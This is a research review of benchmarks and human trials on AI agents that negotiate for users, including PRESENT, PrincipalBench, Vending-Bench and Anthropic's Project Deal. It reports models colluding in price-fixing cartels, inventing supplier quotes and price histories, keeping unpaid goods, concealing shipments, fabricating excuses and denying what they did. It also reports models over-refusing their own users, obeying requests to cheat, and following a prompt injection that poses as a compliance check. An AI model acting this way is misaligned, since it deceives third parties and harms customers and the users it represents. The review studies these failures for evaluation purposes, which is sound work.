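The simulated user in PRESENT has precise preferences and answers every question at once. A real user may be vague, change their mind or ignore messages for a day. Pan and colleagues tested three models as the user, in two games and with three agent models. The rate of misconduct towards the counterparty was 3.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the user, 4.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.9% without a user. Misconduct therefore rose with all three simulated users, but the size of the increase depended on which model played the user. Only trials with people, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, can show how agents behave with real users. The counterparty is also simulated, and an agent that recognises this may treat it differently from a person.

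The judge is a second source of error. To choose it, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand and compared four models against those labels using the F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Over whole negotiations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.84 and the next best model 0.58, so a different judge could have produced quite different rates.

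False alarms matter most when misconduct is rare. If 1% of agents misbehaved and the judge wrongly flagged 1.6% of the others, the measured rate would be 2.6%, which is what was reported for agents without a user. The judge also read the private channel, so it could tell which agents had a user. One person labelled a sample of 20 negotiations, which is too small to rule out that the judge was slightly stricter with agents that had a user. The rate of misconduct towards users is high enough that such errors would distort it less.

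### Loyalty, confidentiality and candour

Liu avoided these sources of error by scripting both the user and the counterparty and checking the record with fixed rules. The resulting benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, pairs each of 252 situations, such as refund disputes and second-hand sales, with seven counterparty tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. In some, the user tightens their limit partway through, and in 10% no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

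Liu tested 17 open models on 1,435 of the scenarios. Faithful success, the headline score, ranged from 6% to 75%.

| Agent | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the user's limit | Agreed to terms below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based agent | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% |
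| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% |

The models mostly respected the limit but often revealed it. Even the best one, Gemma 4 26B, told a company in one scenario that its client wanted $165 and would file a complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145. The company paid $145. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach, so counting only closed deals would have hidden many failures.

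The most damaging tactic was prompt injection, in which the counterparty hides an instruction to the agent in its message, for example by posing as an automated compliance check that needs a passport number. Agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

To measure candour, Liu recorded how often an agent asked its user to approve an amount that the other side had not offered. One model did so in 27% of runs and the rest in at most 7%. This did not count against faithful success. The rules also miss cases where the agent reveals a limit through paraphrase or the pattern of its offers. The scripted counterparty has nothing at stake, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would treat Tom well.

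Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, introduced PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations that test for six kinds of failure:

- The agent reveals a private fact.
- It gives up its user's position under pressure.
- It hints that its user is eager or in a hurry.
- It puts a secret into a document it drafts.
- It betrays a third party's confidence, for instance by naming the witnesses to an incident.
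- It refuses a reasonable request from its own user.

The last kind stops an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of conversations, while GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 27B failed in 54% to 75%. These three leaked private facts in only about 3% of conversations but often refused to help their own user. In Liu's scenarios, the same Qwen model revealed its user's limit a third of the time, so a low leak rate in one benchmark may not carry over to another.

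Li and Shi tried to reduce both failures with prompts and with training, but found that reducing one usually made the other worse. Their loyalty prompt tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. When Liu gave a similar prompt to Qwen3.5 9B, the share of scenarios in which it reached a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Such a prompt might also lead Maria's agent to dismiss Tom's true statement that he needs the bicycle by his daughter's birthday, and neither benchmark would count that as a failure.

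PrincipalBench also uses models as judges, and their scores sometimes differ. After Li and Shi trained a small model to be more loyal, its failures out of 108 fell from 47.8 to 39.2 according to one judge and from 42.6 to 41.4 according to another.

They also cite Anthropic's report that training in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

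### Simulated businesses and absent customers

Few of these tests include a third party who could be harmed. Simulated businesses do, because an agent's dealings with suppliers and competitors affect customers who take no part in them. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can agree on prices.

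A price-fixing agreement is more informative than haggling about w, the weight an agent gives to other people's losses. Suppose 100 people a day buy water at $2 a bottle from vending machines whose operators pay $1 a bottle. The agents running the machines agree to charge $3, and 70 people still buy. Daily profit rises from $100 to $140. Those 70 customers each pay a dollar more, and the 30 who stop buying each lose about 50 cents of value, so customers lose about $85 in total. An agent that weights customers' losses by w gains from the agreement only if 40 − 85w is positive, which requires w to be below 0.47. Refusing to join could therefore reflect moderate concern for customers, which cannot be inferred from any price in a two-party negotiation.

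Several Claude models have joined price-fixing agreements. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

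An agent may refuse to collude because it fears penalties, not because it cares about customers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* finds that Opus 4.8 seemed to decline unethical actions mainly because it feared the consequences. The model called one proposed agreement "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes considered what penalties the simulation might contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics and integrity. The reasons either model gave may not be its real ones, but an agent that behaves well only because it fears penalties may stop when it expects none.

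TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how the model treated suppliers, competitors and customers. Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. Although it had recognised that price-fixing could be illegal, it proposed or joined price agreements, and then broke 11 truces with competitors. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, but that figure is hard to judge without the amount it owed them. A single count of misdeeds would be misleading, because breaking a price agreement deceives a competitor but usually lowers prices for customers.

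Newer models have stopped colluding, but they still deceive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three, but Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Running alone, they ended the year with average balances of $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537 respectively. These balances do not show who lost by these practices. The task was to make as much money as possible, but a real owner might well object to an agent that cheats suppliers in the owner's name.

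### Which scores measure what

The scores fall into three groups, according to whose treatment they record.

| Score | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Due Diligence | Loyalty | Compares the agent with a competent advocate for the user |
| Faithful success | Loyalty | Counts only the user's outcome, authority and secrets |
| Misconduct towards the user in PRESENT | Loyalty | Records whether the user gets a true account |
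| Misconduct towards the counterparty in PRESENT | Conduct towards others | Records false statements and pressure, including careless ones |
| Honesty rating in *Used Car Salesbots?* | Conduct towards others | Rates what the agent tells the other side about its own limit |
| Cartels, invented quotes and withheld refunds | Conduct towards others | Each has an identifiable victim |
| Outcome Optimality and payout | Both | In a fixed-sum task, the user's gain is the counterparty's loss |
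| PrincipalBench failure rate | Both, but mainly loyalty | Adds third parties' confidences to the user's |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench | Both | Rises with good management and with cheating |

The scores for conduct towards others all count prohibited acts, so they do not measure w, which describes how much of the user's money or time an agent would spend to help someone else. A graded-cost test added to an existing benchmark could measure this. Liu's scripted counterparty would suit the test well, because every agent would get the same requests and the same false stories. The evaluator could then report each agent's faithful success and the most it would spend to help as separate results.

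## Trials and surveys with people who are represented by AI agents

In a simulated negotiation, the researcher writes the user's wishes, so the researcher knows what a good result would be. Real users leave some of their wishes unsaid, and they have to live with the deal. A few researchers have let agents act for real users, and others have asked people what they expect of a delegate.

### An office market run by agents

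Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person got a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

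The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants handed over goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs, and they learned which run it was after answering a survey about all four. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

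Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, where the average price was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed runs. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

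An average near the midpoint is weak evidence that the deals were fair. The average would be 4 if every deal was balanced, but also if half the deals scored 2 and half scored 6. Participants would also have needed to know the other person's reservation price to judge how a price divided the gain, and a completed deal doesn't reveal it. The ratings didn't reflect a price difference that is clear in the sales records, so they probably wouldn't reflect moderate differences in how considerate the agents were either.

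Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues, while one wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. This is only weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because participants chose their own instructions and the estimates are imprecise. Aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for having Opus as the seller, and neither effect was statistically significant.

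The trial did not measure how much the agents weighed the other side's interests. Haiku gave the other side a better price both as buyer and as seller, but, as in the simulated markets, prices alone don't show whether it was being generous or bargaining poorly.

The published messages give more hints of how the agents treated other people. In one exchange, the agent selling the folding bike volunteered that the bike was about ten years old and needed some work, the kind of disclosure Tom would want about the brake. The buyer's agent had advertised that it could spend up to $100, yet the seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up the excuse that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic does not report how often agents disclosed faults or made things up, so these examples remain anecdotes.

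Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), points to a more basic problem, which is that agents may know too little about the people they represent. Employees in six offices exchanged books through agents. After a chat of about five minutes, each agent ranked ten books by how much it thought its user would like them. Agents and users agreed on 61% of pairs of books, when guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mostly because of this lack of information, not because the agents traded badly. Agents that know this little about their users' tastes are also unlikely to know how much trouble their users would take for a stranger, unless they ask.

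### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much control people should keep. They recruited 243 people online, in groups of three, to trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each player knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

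- The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate chose the move and made it, and the player could not intervene.

Players could decline the help on any turn. The researchers expressed each group's total gain, or surplus, as a share of the largest possible gain. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had averaged 0.537.

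| Help available | Change in group surplus | Joint gain per AI-assisted trade | Joint gain per manual trade | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 19% |

Only access to the delegate raised the group's surplus significantly (p = 0.033), and that result was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Part of the gain may also come from chance or from differences between the new participants and those in the earlier experiment. The gain implies an average of about 0.62 in delegate games, whereas groups made up entirely of these agents reached 0.595 in simulation. People made about half the proposals in delegate games themselves, so it would be surprising if they had really outdone the agents.

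Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to how players used the adviser and the coach. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger. They kept about 70% of their own drafts after hearing from the coach. People playing without AI had also favoured cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its suggestions.

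### Whether a larger joint gain shows concern

It is tempting to read a higher joint surplus as a sign that the delegate cared about everyone at the table. But a selfish trader also likes trades that create more value, because there is more to take. Suppose a player can propose any of three trades, all of which the partner would accept:

| Trade | Proposer's gain | Partner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
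| Small, even swap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Larger swap that favours the proposer | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Larger swap with equal gains | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A proposer with w = 0 picks the middle trade, which raises the total from 2.0 to 3.2 but leaves the partner no better off than the small swap would. Only a proposer with w above one half would pick the last trade, because the proposer gives up 0.4 for the partner to gain 0.8. An evaluator would therefore need to see how each trade divided the gain. Zhu and colleagues published only the totals, though they recommend measuring the split in future.

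The results offer indirect evidence that the delegate was not exploiting the other players. In delegate games, people who never used AI for a proposal earned an average of 0.218, compared with 0.179 for players in the earlier experiment and 0.201 for those who used the delegate. However, the increase over the earlier players was not quite significant (p = 0.054), and people who declined help may have been better traders. Adviser games had about as many AI-assisted trades, of similar value, but players who declined help there did no better than the earlier players.

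Even if the benefit to others is real, it could be a by-product of looking for trades that profit the user. Tom would welcome that benefit, but he couldn't count on it in a sale where only the price is left to settle. The players also didn't know when others were using AI, and they might have been more suspicious of the same offers if they had.

### What people ask a delegate to do

When an agent treats someone badly, its user may have told it to. Trials isolate the user's influence when they use an agent that only follows simple rules, because such an agent has no tendencies of its own.

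Before people commonly delegated to language models, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss, reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Six players each started with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose their remaining units.

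When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person had to choose one of five simple programs to play the whole game, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when people set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. Even if the two delegation conditions are combined, there are so few groups that chance alone would produce a gap this large between delegating and playing for oneself about one time in five. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper, that COVID-19 prevented further sessions. Most participants were university students.

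Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation worked as a commitment, because a person who chooses a program in advance cannot stop contributing halfway through out of temptation or anger. Even a selfish player will contribute if they expect their contribution to be needed. If the other five players put in 100 units between them, a player who adds 20 keeps 20, while one who adds nothing keeps only 4 on average.

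The same reasoning may explain why these results differ from those with human agents in the dictator game, where people hired agents who gave recipients less. A dictator loses every dollar given away, but players in this game lose nearly everything if the group gives too little. Bargaining over the price of a bicycle is closer to the dictator game, so Maria would have more reason to want a tough agent.

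A larger set of experiments tested whether delegation makes people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the numbers they reported from ten die rolls, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them.

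| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for training the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The programs did what people had set them to do, so the whole decline came from the people. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague controls let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. The 15% figure may slightly exaggerate the effect, because anyone who set the dial one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

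To study the agent's part, they then gave people and language models the same written instructions. When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying earned them more. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in a tax task. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for people, so it reflects the agents' tendencies rather than the wording.

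In the die-roll task, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask models to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. In the tax task, they wanted models to declare an average of 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted human agents to declare. The greater risk in these tasks therefore came from how readily the models obeyed requests to cheat. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced it much less, except with GPT-4.

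The tax task is especially relevant because the loss fell on an absent party, the Red Cross. Participants earned money and declared it, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the charity. The charity loses a dollar for each dollar of tax the user avoids, so, as with haggling over price, an agent with moderate concern for the charity would still obey an instruction to underreport unless it also objected to lying. A refusal is therefore evidence of honesty but provides little information about w.

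### What people expect of a delegate

In the survey of British adults described earlier, Niszczota and Antoniou found that participants approved less of a model's offers than of a person's, though they still favoured an equal split. Participants rated offers on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate, which the researchers scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Ratings were significantly lower for a model on eight of the 11 possible splits. The largest gap, 0.21 for an offer of £4, was still less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

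The gap for an equal split was almost as large, at 0.20. People therefore seem to object partly to a model making the decision, whatever it decides. For offers of £8 or more, they did not clearly distinguish between a model and a person.

A second experiment brought the total number of participants to 2,658. In it, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They also judged the rejection of low offers similarly whether the offers came from a model or a person.

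Surprisingly, when an offer gave the responder six or more of the ten units, people found it more acceptable to reject if a model had made it, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it represents. Raters may also have thought that such an offer was a mistake and that a decent person wouldn't profit from it.

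This evidence suggests that many people would disapprove if Maria's agent drove a hard bargain with Tom, and also if it gave her money away. But it doesn't show how Maria would feel about her own agent, because the ratings concern a windfall rather than the owner's own bicycle, and participants were predicting how most people would judge strangers.

### How people respond to fair agents

What people call appropriate may differ from how they treat an agent when money is at stake. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Each student played ten rounds with a new partner each time, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas:

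- The selfish agents pursued only their own interest.
- The cooperative agents aimed to help the human player.
- The fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint interest, with slight priority to their own.

In terms of the weighted sum, the fair persona describes a w somewhat below 1.

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents and least with the selfish ones. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers told students which partners were machines.

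Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable than human partners, so dislike does not explain why they took advantage of these agents. When asked what other people would do in the same position, some students expected them to cooperate in return and some expected them to exploit the agents. The fair agents sometimes defected, which made exploiting them less attractive. The agents in this experiment did not represent anyone, but if a cooperative agent had been playing with Maria's money, the exploitation would have left her with less money.

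The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, and they think this behavior resembles how people stop cooperating with those who don't reciprocate. But the comparison is mainly between three personas that also differed in many other ways, so it doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation. An agent that breaks promises would also be a poor model for a delegate, since Maria has to answer for the promises her agent makes to Tom.

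### What real participants add, and who is still missing

A simulated user can report only the satisfaction that its prompt implies. The office market showed that real users may be content with an agent that costs them money. The die-roll experiments showed that the controls a company offers can change what users ask for. Neither effect would appear in a benchmark that fixes the user's wishes in advance.

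These trials also have limits. The table lists who took part, how much they could gain, and whether anyone outside the exchange could lose from it.

| Trial | Participants | Money at stake | Absent party who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, office market | 69 volunteers from one AI company | Median price of $12 | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues | 243 people recruited online | Average bonus of $4.50 | None |
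| Köbis and colleagues, die rolls | Americans matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity | At most 60 cents | None |
| Köbis and colleagues, tax | Similar | 35% of the income from a short task | The Red Cross |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,152 students | 31 to 111 yuan in total pay | None |

Anthropic's volunteers were unusually willing to trust an AI system, and they would see the other party at work the next day. Both facts could have made the bargaining gentler than it would be between strangers. Small stakes could distort the results in either direction, since people may cheat more readily over a few cents or may not bother.

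A repeat of the office market could measure regard for others directly. Before trading, each user would state privately how much trouble they would take for a colleague, and the researcher would give a randomly chosen half of the agents their users' answers. Every agent would then face a test like the one for simulated sales, with chances to offer help that takes different amounts of effort, such as looking for a manual or carrying the item to another floor. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the users' wishes from the agents' defaults. Some goods could have a small fault that matters only to someone in the buyer's home, such as a puzzle with missing pieces that the buyer wants for a child. The researcher could record whether the seller's agent mentions the fault before the buyer's agent asks.
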